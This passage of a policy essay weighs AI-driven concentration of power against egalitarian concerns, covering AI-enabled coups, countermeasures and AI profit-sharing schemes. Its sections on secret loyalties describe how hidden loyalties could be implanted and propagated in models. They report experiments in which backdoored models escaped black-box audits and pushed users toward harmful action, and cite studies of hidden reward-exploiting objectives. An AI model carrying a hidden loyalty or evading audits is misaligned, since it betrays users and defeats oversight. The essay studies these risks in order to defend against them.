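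In the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If *d* is the rate of destroyers, the formula becomes

*V*(*N*) = *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)<sup>*N*</sup> − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that there is no destroyer. The second subtracts the chance that there is no destroyer, no devoted person and no rival. In the table, devoted people and rivals stay at one in 10,000 each.

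| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value if one person in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | almost 0 |

At these rates the best number of powerholders is about 26,500, with an expected value of 0.48. Forethought guesses that destroyers make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people. Across that range the best number ranges only from about 5,500 to 50,000, so it depends less on this guess than on the others. But even at the lowest rate, eight billion powerholders would include about 80 destroyers.

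If one person could do that much damage, it would be a strong argument against giving everyone power. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, because other powerholders would probably foresee the danger. They could, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. If there is a 5 percent chance that a lone destroyer could succeed, and one person in a million is a destroyer, sharing power among eight billion people gives an expected value of 0.475, compared with 0.499 for the best possible number. Excluding nearly everyone would then raise the expected value by about 5 percent.

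The danger also depends on what kind of power people have. In the model, each powerholder independently controls resources, but a destroyer with only one vote in eight billion could do very little.

### Goods that everyone values a little

The auction model works only if few people want distant galaxies. If many people want them for incompatible purposes, they might still agree to pay for a moral public good that they all value slightly. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

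Suppose each person values a unit spent on their own project at 1 and a unit spent on the shared good at *m*, which is less than 1. Person *i*'s utility is *u<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* + *my*, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is spending on their own project and *y* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. If all *N* people move one unit to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains *mN*. They all benefit as long as

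*N* ≥ 1/*m*

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as flourishing civilisations. Acting separately, each would fill their galaxy with copies. If they all agreed to create civilisations instead, each person would be a thousand times better off by their own standards, because there would be a million galaxies of civilisations, each worth a thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of their copies.

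*The value of moral diversity* treats every power of ten for *m* between one in a million and one as equally likely. There is then a one in six chance that ten powerholders would be enough and a two in three chance that 10,000 would be, while a million would always be enough. The limit of a million therefore comes from the range chosen for *m*. In the companion essay, Forethought considers it somewhat plausible that people will value their own projects a few billion times as much as shared ones, in which case billions of powerholders might be useful.

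Sharing power among many people is not enough to ensure that shared goods are funded, because everyone would prefer that the others pay. Forethought once hoped that advanced AI would solve this problem by making contracts easier to enforce, but has found the problem surprisingly hard to solve. People might even change their own values so that they no longer wanted a shared good and could refuse to contribute to it. Taxation has the best historical record as a solution. The companion essay therefore recommends sharing power widely under a government that can collect taxes, and warns against dividing the world into millions of independent territories.

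Without such a government, spreading power could reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each person keeps up to 10 for personal use and gives the rest to a shared good. A dictator would give 90 units, while ten people with 10 units each would give nothing. But people might instead devote a fixed fraction of their resources to moral causes, as many seem to do now, in which case the total given would not depend on how many people hold power.

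People may also agree on a good that isn't the best one. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a benefit to the nation one hundredth as much as a private good, and a benefit to everyone one ten-thousandth as much. The nationalist therefore gains ten times as much from a pact with one billion compatriots as from a pact with ten billion people worldwide. A large coalition could also form around something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

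Forethought also describes why even a selfish dictator might fund shared goods. The universe may contain a great many distant agents who reason as the dictator does. On some decision theories, choosing the shared good is evidence that those agents will choose it too, which could make it worth choosing for selfish reasons. If dictators reasoned this way, the number of powerholders on Earth would hardly affect how well shared goods were funded. But probably few rulers would act on such a theory.

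### Better reflection

Powerholders could also improve one another's values through argument, whereas a lone dictator can avoid critics. Forethought expects most of the benefit of having equals to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other and don't surround themselves with flatterers.

A larger group might include people whose rare moral views contain an important insight. Ordinary citizens could also argue for such views, but they might lack access to the best AI, or those in power might not listen. Forethought also imagines "superreflectors", powerholders who would have their AI systems find the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. One such person might discover everything separate advocates would contribute. If between one in ten and one in 10,000 people are superreflectors, there is little to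 gain from having more than about 10,000 powerholders.

This is the least mathematical of the models, and it supports the smallest numbers. It also shows why the number of people alone can be misleading, since a few dozen people from opposing political traditions could learn more from each other than several thousand who already agree.

### Powerholders who resemble one another

All these figures depend on the assumption that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living people do. Forethought calls this a major limitation, especially when the group is small. People who carried out a coup from inside an AI laboratory would probably know each other and have similar backgrounds.

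Shared values can greatly reduce the expected value in the auction model. If 1,000 powerholders belong to ten groups of 100, and everyone in a group has the same values, they count as only ten independent draws, and the expected value falls from 0.09 to 0.001. Unequal resources have a similar effect, since a thousand powerholders offer little diversity if one of them owns nearly everything.

People who seize power may also have worse values than average, as MacAskill argues about likely dictators. If only one in 100,000 of them were devoted and one in 10,000 were rivals, a group of 10,000 would have an expected value of 0.06 instead of 0.43. Enlarging the group could not raise that value above 0.09, so changing who joins it would do more good.

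Forethought also leaves out the unfairness of extreme concentration and the illegitimacy of taking power by means such as a coup. Its best guess is that the ideal amount of moral diversity is greater than its models suggest, but it does not say by how much.

### What equal standing requires

The models omit unfairness and illegitimacy, which are among the relational egalitarian's main concerns. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces one version of these concerns to ancient Rome. A slave whose master allowed every liberty was still a slave, because those liberties depended on the master's will. Pettit defines a person as dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them in this way, even if he lets them speak freely at election time.

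A group can dominate people. A million rulers would dominate eight billion subjects even if they never interfered with them, and adding a second million rulers would not change this for the people still excluded from power. The same would be true if the rulers were the devoted people in Forethought's model.

Pettit requires that everyone be secure in their basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs. He quotes Cicero on liberty: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". He does not require that everyone have the same amount of everything. The security must be good enough for people to pass what he calls the eyeball test, which means they can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Social norms can provide some of this security, and trivial kinds of interference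 may not matter.

Kolodny (2023) thinks the fundamental concern is inferiority and that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. According to Sharp's (2023) review of Kolodny's book, claims of this kind can't be reduced to a claim to have our situation improved.

These two accounts could disagree about rule through AI. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a person is subordinate only if they register the other's greater power, for example by submitting to it, and only within a genuine relationship between human beings. Subjects who dealt with courteous AI officials and never learned who controlled those officials might not count as subordinate. They would still count as dominated, because Pettit holds that people can lack freedom without knowing it.

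For Anderson, relating as equals also requires each person to accept an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. In political discussion, this means that everyone may take part and that others must listen and respond. A million powerholders could debate carefully among themselves without having to justify their decisions to the rest of the world. Such debates might satisfy the model of better reflection but would not meet Anderson's requirement.

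Some philosophers doubt that unequal political power is itself a form of social inequality. *Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that unequal power creates social inequality only through its effects, if at all. Someone who accepts this would need evidence that a ruling million would treat other people as inferiors. Such evidence would not be hard to find in the history of ruling classes, but the egalitarian objection to rule by a million people would no longer hold in every possible case.

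### Enough powerholders or everyone

If there are no destroyers, increasing the number of rulers from ten to a million raises the value in the auction model from almost its lowest to its highest. It would do little for a relational egalitarian, because 7,999 of every 8,000 people would still have no share in power. Increasing the number from a million to eight billion achieves nearly everything the egalitarian wants without adding any value in the model.

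This difference matters in practice if voters count as powerholders, because over two billion people live in electoral democracies, according to 80,000 Hours. In the auction model, the number of powerholders could fall to a million without any loss. A longtermist who relied on the model alone would have a strong reason to stop a dictator, but no reason to keep the other 1,999 million voters from losing power.

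Longtermists can find a reason to spread power widely in some of the usual arguments for democracy. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who discussed their paper *Liberalism Forever* with Forethought in July 2026, argue that these would still hold if AI matched human abilities. A government that needs the support of many people has an incentive to serve them, and democratic institutions help it make promises that others can believe. They think the argument that voters collectively make well-informed decisions will become weaker, and they warn that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive.

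Equal votes would also avoid some of the problems in Forethought's models. Eight billion citizens under one government could tax themselves to pay for shared goods, and the law could stop any one of them from acting as a destroyer. But a devoted minority of one person in 10,000 would lose every vote. The auction model works because those few people own resources and can use them without a majority's approval. A longtermist might therefore want individuals to have equal votes and also control part of the universe's resources. An egalitarian could accept this if ownership gave nobody power over other people's basic liberties.

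The two views may still rank the dangers differently. Forethought concludes that coups by small groups are especially important to prevent, compared with more diffuse concentration such as rising wealth inequality. This follows from a model in which almost all the benefit of spreading power comes from having a million powerholders rather than ten. A relational egalitarian would oppose the coup just as firmly, but would think it nearly as bad if everyone else depended on a million owners.

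## Preventing AI-enabled coups

Longtermists and relational egalitarians both oppose a seizure of power by a small group, so preventing one is a natural candidate for a shared priority. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* through Forethought, describing how AI could make coups easier and what companies and governments could do about it. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can operate robots well enough to replace soldiers.

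### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and engineers might never decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson says this arrangement would violate the spirit of the US Constitution but might not be clearly illegal, because the Constitution's writers did not have a robot army in mind. A war, or the threat of one, would give the president a reason to deploy the robots quickly.

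Secret loyalties would more likely serve an executive at the company that builds the AI. If AI systems did most of the company's research, its chief executive could order them to build the same hidden loyalty into every later generation, and the army could eventually adopt some of those systems. Davidson thinks this plan is technically harder than a president's. Someone might keep an old copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with better tests. The executive would also need to control enough of the hundreds of different AI systems an army would use.

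Exclusive access is when a few people have much more powerful AI than everyone else. One reason this can happen is that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. People with that advantage might hack into the army's weapons or build their own in automated factories. A head of state could also use the more powerful AI to find legal loopholes, plan election campaigns and spread propaganda.

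These factors can reinforce one another. For example, AI researchers that openly obey a chief executive could help create secret loyalties, and exclusive access would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect.

### Why coups have needed other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies. Davidson explains why with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, often by capturing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because nobody knows how many others would resist.

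The same logic protects a stable democracy. American soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution, so a plotter would have trouble persuading anyone that the coup had support. Plotters also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread.

AI could remove this protection partly because copies of one system behave alike. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half a percent. Now suppose 50 copies of one AI system replace the officers, and the system's training has a 10 percent chance of making it refuse. Either all the copies refuse or none do, so the plot has a 90 percent chance of getting past them. The real contrast is less extreme because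 officers influence one another, but replacing them with copies of one system would still leave far fewer independent decisions that could stop the plot.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson calls the full replacement of humans a "phase shift". A leader whose officials merely use AI still needs them. But even a partly automated army could be dangerous. A coup could succeed if a tenth of the army's systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

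### How likely a coup is

The Cognitive Revolution interview is a repost of the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), released on 17 July. In his introduction to the repost, Nathan Labenz summarised Davidson's estimate as roughly a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 percent for a coup without AI.

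In the August interview, Davidson again gave about 10 percent, this time for the United States, and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would try to increase their own influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If both of these steps had a 40 percent chance, the combined chance would be 16 percent, which he treated as roughly consistent with his estimate. He wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route independently had a 10 percent chance, the total would be 19 percent.

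### Countermeasures

Law-following AI would replace some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide. Developers would train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, including orders to take part in a coup. This would change current practice, in which military AI follows instructions and human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are legal. Developers would also face difficult choices, such as what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Some dangerous acts, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, may not be illegal, so developers would need to prohibit them separately.

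Forethought also suggests that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that humans should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests that the weapons should never be allowed to fire on a country's own citizens.

Companies can publish the rules they train their models to follow, so that outsiders can object to dangerous rules. For military systems, they could publish a redacted version and show the full rules to several independent bodies. Companies can also write limits into government contracts, an approach at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War.

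Internal security has to protect a model from the company's own leaders as well as outsiders. Forethought recommends that separate teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code. The company can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal any later change to its parameters. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that tampering leaves traces in logs, data and code histories that investigators can examine.

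Companies can reduce exclusive access by sharing powerful AI with auditors, employees and legislators from every major party. Forethought wants planning and strategy tools to be widely available, but would give hacking tools first to people who defend important systems. Anthropic's Glasswing programme similarly lets partners strengthen their defences before the company releases a model with much better hacking abilities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* welcomes the precedent but points out that it lets one company decide whom to trust.

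Governments could also buy AI systems from more than one supplier. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down. If each company's system independently had a 10 percent chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that both did would be 1 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the same person had tampered with both.

A determined leader might abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a contract alone, and that legislators and companies would resist losing access they already had. It also expects many potential usurpers to be opportunists who would take an easy chance to seize power but would not spend years creating one.

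### Testing for secret loyalties

Most of these countermeasures would be much weaker if a model could hide a loyalty and still pass inspection. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed that behaviour while the model was in use, but a deliberate secret loyalty could be much harder to notice.

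In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in the system that graded the model's answers, rather than to serve a particular person or group. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

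In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were secretly loyal to a particular politician. In about 70 percent of test conversations with the triggering circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on that politician's behalf. They almost never did this for another politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

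Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their responses, a method known as black-box auditing. They tried five techniques, such as questioning a model directly or writing the start of its answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. They checked 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate across techniques and models |
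|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician whom the loyalty serves | 0–17% |

None of the 1,350 responses at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, only about 5 percent of responses did. An automated auditing agent that could adapt its questions during a conversation also failed at the first three levels.

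When the agent knew both the politician and the triggering circumstances, it elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model produced similar responses in 70 percent of conversations before anyone had given it a loyalty, so an auditor needs to compare a suspect model with an ordinary one. A search without good leads could also become very large. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries in each of 100 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would require 200,000 conversations.

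Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 conversations for signs of tampering. When one conversation in eight was the result of tampering, so were five of the seven that got the highest rating, and when only about one in 32 was, so was one of the three that got it. These samples are small, and in the first, the monitor gave its highest rating to fewer than half of the expected number of tampered conversations. But investigators need only one good lead to look more closely, though a sophisticated attacker might avoid leaving such obvious evidence.

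Auditors have done better against models that were not trained to hide their behaviour. In a 2026 test, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an automated assistant five models, three of which had been trained to commit sabotage. They correctly identified all three, but those models had not been trained to evade an audit. In Anthropic's AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, some models confessed on more than half of the test prompts. After training that discouraged confession, the most resistant models confessed less than 2 percent of the time.

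These experiments support Forethought's recommendation that auditors get access to model internals, training data and development records. A law that only required companies to let auditors question a finished model could give false reassurance. But the loyalty experiment used small models, so its detection rates may not apply to the most capable systems or to the best audits companies can now perform.

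### Whether prevention would freeze an unequal order

Preventing coups protects the existing legal order, which is very unequal. Someone with little power under current laws might not want millions of AI systems enforcing those laws. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar concern with Davidson, pointing out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following AI might "lock in too much". If California illegally declared independence with wide public support, human soldiers could decide at the time whom to support. Training would already have determined how an automated army responded, perhaps without anyone having considered the question.

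Egalitarians have a particular reason to worry because breaking the law has often helped people whom the law treated as inferiors. Black Americans who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 risked arrest, and their protests helped end segregation. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, but cheap AI labour could let them prosecute every protester who breaks the law. In an autocracy, AI that follows the law may end up obeying the autocrat.

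One reply is that laws can be changed by legal means. A legislature could still raise taxes or extend the vote, and law-following AI would then respect the new rules. Developers could also give AI a narrower duty to refuse to help anyone seize power, without requiring it to enforce every minor statute. A ban on firing at citizens would protect protesters too. For constitutional disputes, Davidson suggests that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted reasonably and in good faith.

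These replies are fairly convincing in a democracy, where people can challenge inequality through elections and a successful coup would end that. They are much less convincing in countries whose laws prevent peaceful change. Longtermists should share some of this concern, since making today's laws impossible to challenge would be a form of lock-in.

### Whether publicity would backfire

Talking about coups could also make them more likely. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity could give ambitious people ideas and mobilise those who would lose from new safeguards. Publicity could also lead people to try to seize power because they expect their rivals to do so. Government oversight that stopped a company's coup could give officials the control they need to stage one themselves.

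How much a potential usurper could learn from publicity about AI-enabled coups depends on which details it includes. A president could think of making military robots personally loyal without reading about it, and Davidson calls that strategy "quite obvious". Instructions for hiding an AI system's loyalty from auditors would be far more useful to a plotter. 80,000 Hours therefore favours work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency measures, over detailed descriptions of possible coups. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

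Davidson also recommends less accusatory language in many settings. An engineer can promote "system integrity" without suggesting that the chief executive is planning a coup. The term means that a system does what its makers say and nobody has tampered with it, which a military buying AI would also want for ordinary security reasons.

Forethought argues that powerful people should support safeguards because they cannot be sure who would win a scramble for control. That is a good reason to agree on rules early, but it weakens once someone has a large lead in AI and expects to win. A leader who fears a coup might also put political allies in charge of AI companies, which would make the danger worse. Safeguards that divide control between institutions are less vulnerable to this problem than ones that give a trusted official more power.

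### What each view gains

Egalitarians and longtermists both have good reason to support coup prevention if its designers avoid these side effects. The case is especially strong for longtermists, because a coup in a leading AI country could begin the process of entrenchment that MacAskill describes. Suppose the chance of a coup is 10 percent. If, for illustration, half of successful plotters would establish a permanent regime and countermeasures would prevent one coup in five, the countermeasures would reduce the chance of permanent dictatorship by one percentage point. A longtermist would value even a much smaller reduction. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to a takeover by AI itself, but thinks additional work on coups may be more valuable because so few people do it.

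Egalitarians have reason to prevent AI-enabled coups because doing so would protect people from domination, including people alive today. But it would leave the present distribution of income and power unchanged, so someone who cannot vote or earn a living would gain little in the near term. Forethought's countermeasures are also designed mainly for democracies. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of AI concentrating power further, and says that preventing it there sometimes feels hopeless.

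A prioritarian could compare a $10 million prevention programme with cash transfers. Giving someone who lives on $3 a day an extra $1,000 would nearly double their income for a year, and the budget could do this for up to 10,000 people. If the programme instead reduced the chance of a US coup by 0.01 percentage points, it would spare about 34,000 of roughly 340 million Americans from dictatorship in expectation. The prioritarian would have to weigh the greater poverty of the cash recipients against the possibly much longer harm to Americans living under a dictatorship. The evidence on the effects of cash transfers is also far better than the evidence on the effects of any coup-prevention programme.

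The two sides may also want somewhat different programmes. Davidson describes a "hard-nosed, longtermist lens" on which a coup in a weak country matters less, because its dictator would probably not control much of the long-run future. An egalitarian has no reason to care less about the people living there. Egalitarians and longtermists could also disagree about how many people should have access to powerful AI, for the same reasons they disagree about the number of powerholders.

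They can still support many of the same measures in the United States, including law-following military AI and thorough audits.

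## Sharing the wealth from AI

Sharing the profits from AI would directly reduce income inequality, while preventing a coup would leave it as it is now. Egalitarians who care about unequal shares may therefore prefer to work on profit sharing. Longtermists have a less direct interest in profit sharing, which depends on whether great wealth would let its owners take control of governments.

### From wages to capital income

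Most of what an economy produces becomes income either for workers or for the owners of capital, which means machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour. In rich countries, owners have historically received between 20 and 40 percent. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing until a war or another shock interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI and robots.

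They think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed people to use it. As owners accumulate more equipment, each new piece earns less, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Workers, meanwhile, become more valuable because each has more equipment to use. This has kept the owners' share of income from growing without limit. If robots can do all the work themselves, an additional robot stays useful however many there are, so this limit on the owners' share no longer applies.

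Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, if *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(*K*/*L*)<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>

Suppose capital earns 30 percent of all income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is negative and capital's share falls to about 4 percent. If σ is 2, its share rises to 58 percent, and another tenfold increase takes it to 81 percent. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel, who cite the review, expect AI to change this.

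Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that in all the standard models of automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Wages could still rise in these models, but more slowly than income from capital.

### Who owns the capital

A shift towards capital income would increase inequality because people own very unequal amounts of capital. On the Gini scale from 0 to 100, Trammell and Patel put US income before redistribution at 42 and US wealth at 75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Shares in public companies are more concentrated still:

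| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock they owned in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City plays no part in making chips, robots or electricity, so automation would probably add little to its value. The companies that gain most may be start-ups whose shares ordinary savers cannot buy. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

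Differences in saving and returns would then compound. If two families start with equal fortunes, one growing at 8 percent a year and the other at 5 percent, the first will be about 17 times as large after a century. Today, the poorer family's children could still earn good wages. In a fully automated economy, Trammell and Patel think, a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever rebuild it. Almost everything would eventually belong to the heirs of whoever was richest when automation arrived, and among them to those who saved the most.

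If production no longer needed workers, poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, largely by importing equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. Most could not rely on natural resources instead, because only about 5 percent of world income goes to the owners of natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

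### How far the shift could go

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at every task, getting there would require capital to accumulate without limit, and investors would keep adding to it only if returns stayed high enough forever. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a further 3 percent for waiting, every new machine has to earn at least 33 percent a year. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

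The blogger thezvi adds in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel assume a stable world that continues to support human life and in which families can pass on their wealth. If AI systems or a dictator took the wealth, it would matter little who had owned it before.

These objections leave much of the egalitarian's original problem unsolved. If capital's share of income were 70 percent, most income would still depend on ownership, and the poorest half of Americans own about 1 percent of the stock. But the objections weaken the prediction that would matter most to a longtermist, that a few families will end up with nearly everything.

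### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is a contract in which AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed this contract, with companies making the promise before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea.

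The amount a company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| 10–100% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion that year. They estimated that the commitment would have an expected cost of about $649 million in present value for a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of such profits. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave $414 million, so the commitment would have been expensive but not absurd. They think US law would permit it for the same reason it permits stock options. Courts judge such a commitment by its value when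 the company made it, and a payment that will probably never come due has little value.

An obvious objection to such a contract is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation might be better, and would let a contract reduce what a company owes if its taxes are high. But a contract needs only the consent of the companies that sign it, and it can send money abroad, which national taxes rarely do. O'Keefe and colleagues are more worried that companies will find ways to avoid paying what they owe under the contract.

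### Who would pay first

According to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output will be about $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. A company would therefore owe money once its annual profit passed $126.3 billion.

The chipmaker NVIDIA reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and $59.7 billion for the quarter before. In half a year, it earned almost enough to pass the annual threshold. If it earned $65.3 billion in each of four quarters, its profit would be $261.2 billion, or 0.21 percent of world output. With profit π and world output *G*, a company in this bracket owes

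0.01 × (π − 0.001*G*)

For Nvidia that is 1 percent of $134.9 billion, or about $1.35 billion a year. The company returned about 20 times as much to its shareholders in the October quarter alone. The donation would come to 17 cents per person if it were divided equally among everyone in the world. If the contract instead measured world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries, the threshold would be about $223 billion and Nvidia would owe only $384 million.

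Anthropic's annual profit is far below $126.3 billion, so it would owe nothing. A chipmaker would therefore pay before Anthropic did. Trammell and Patel describe a similar pattern with earlier technologies such as railways, where most of the gains went to people who shipped goods by rail rather than to the railways' owners or engineers. A clause that only AI developers signed could miss most of the profits from AI.

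The sums become large only if a single company comes to dominate the world economy. With world output at its 2026 level, the clause would require these payments:

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Annual donation | Donation as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion | 0.21% | $1.35 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion | 0.9% |
| $6.3 trillion | 5% | $1.02 trillion | 16% |
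| $12.6 trillion | 10% | $2.28 trillion | 18% |
| $31.6 trillion | 25% | $11.8 trillion | 37% |

Under the clause, a company with profits equal to a quarter of world output would donate enough to give everyone about $1,470 a year, more than a year's income for someone living on $3 a day. But if ten companies each earned 1 percent of world output, they would donate about $114 billion in total, a twentieth of what one company with the same total profit would donate. The clause therefore insures against one company earning a very large share of world output, but it would do little about a general shift of income from workers to shareholders.

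Another reason longtermists might value the clause is that companies may neglect safety when racing for an enormous prize, and a promise to give much of it away makes winning less valuable. The effect may be small, because the winner would still keep most of the money and all of the control.

### Taxes, funds and accounts

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital worldwide, at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They regard this as essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality in a fully automated economy. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment for every baby. People tend to care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. They also discuss making it easier for small savers to invest in fast-growing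 companies and requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth.

Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers for as long as their labour matters. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will invest less until returns before tax have risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. An agreement among all countries would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

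The objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out a dividend. In Albrecht's model, a small tax eventually costs workers about as much in wages as it raises in revenue. Paying that revenue out equally would benefit people with low wages or no job and leave well-paid workers worse off. Larger taxes cost workers more than they raise. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, but think the loss is acceptable for anyone who wants to limit inequality. They add that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would avoid discouraging saving. But that tax alone would not stop capital ownership from becoming concentrated.

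American politicians have proposed more modest measures. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, which could own assets on the public's behalf, but the order set aside no money for it. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies, with the revenue going to workers harmed by automation. That month, Anthropic published a list of ideas for policymakers that included taxes on the use of AI and national wealth funds with stakes in AI companies, without committing itself to any of them.

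One measure in a US tax act of July 2025 spreads share ownership, although Congress did not design it for AI. The federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds of mostly US shares. The technology entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan later pledged $6.25 billion to add $250 each for about 25 million other children. If shares return 7 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 will grow to about $3,400 by the time a child turns 18. That would help a poor family, but it would replace only a small fraction of a lifetime's wages.

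### A national or a global dividend

All of these American measures leave out the world's poorest people. Suppose a government or company has $1 trillion a year from AI to share:

| Who receives the money | Number of people | Annual payment each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | $2,941 |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $125 |
| People living on less than $3 a day | 800 million | $1,250 |

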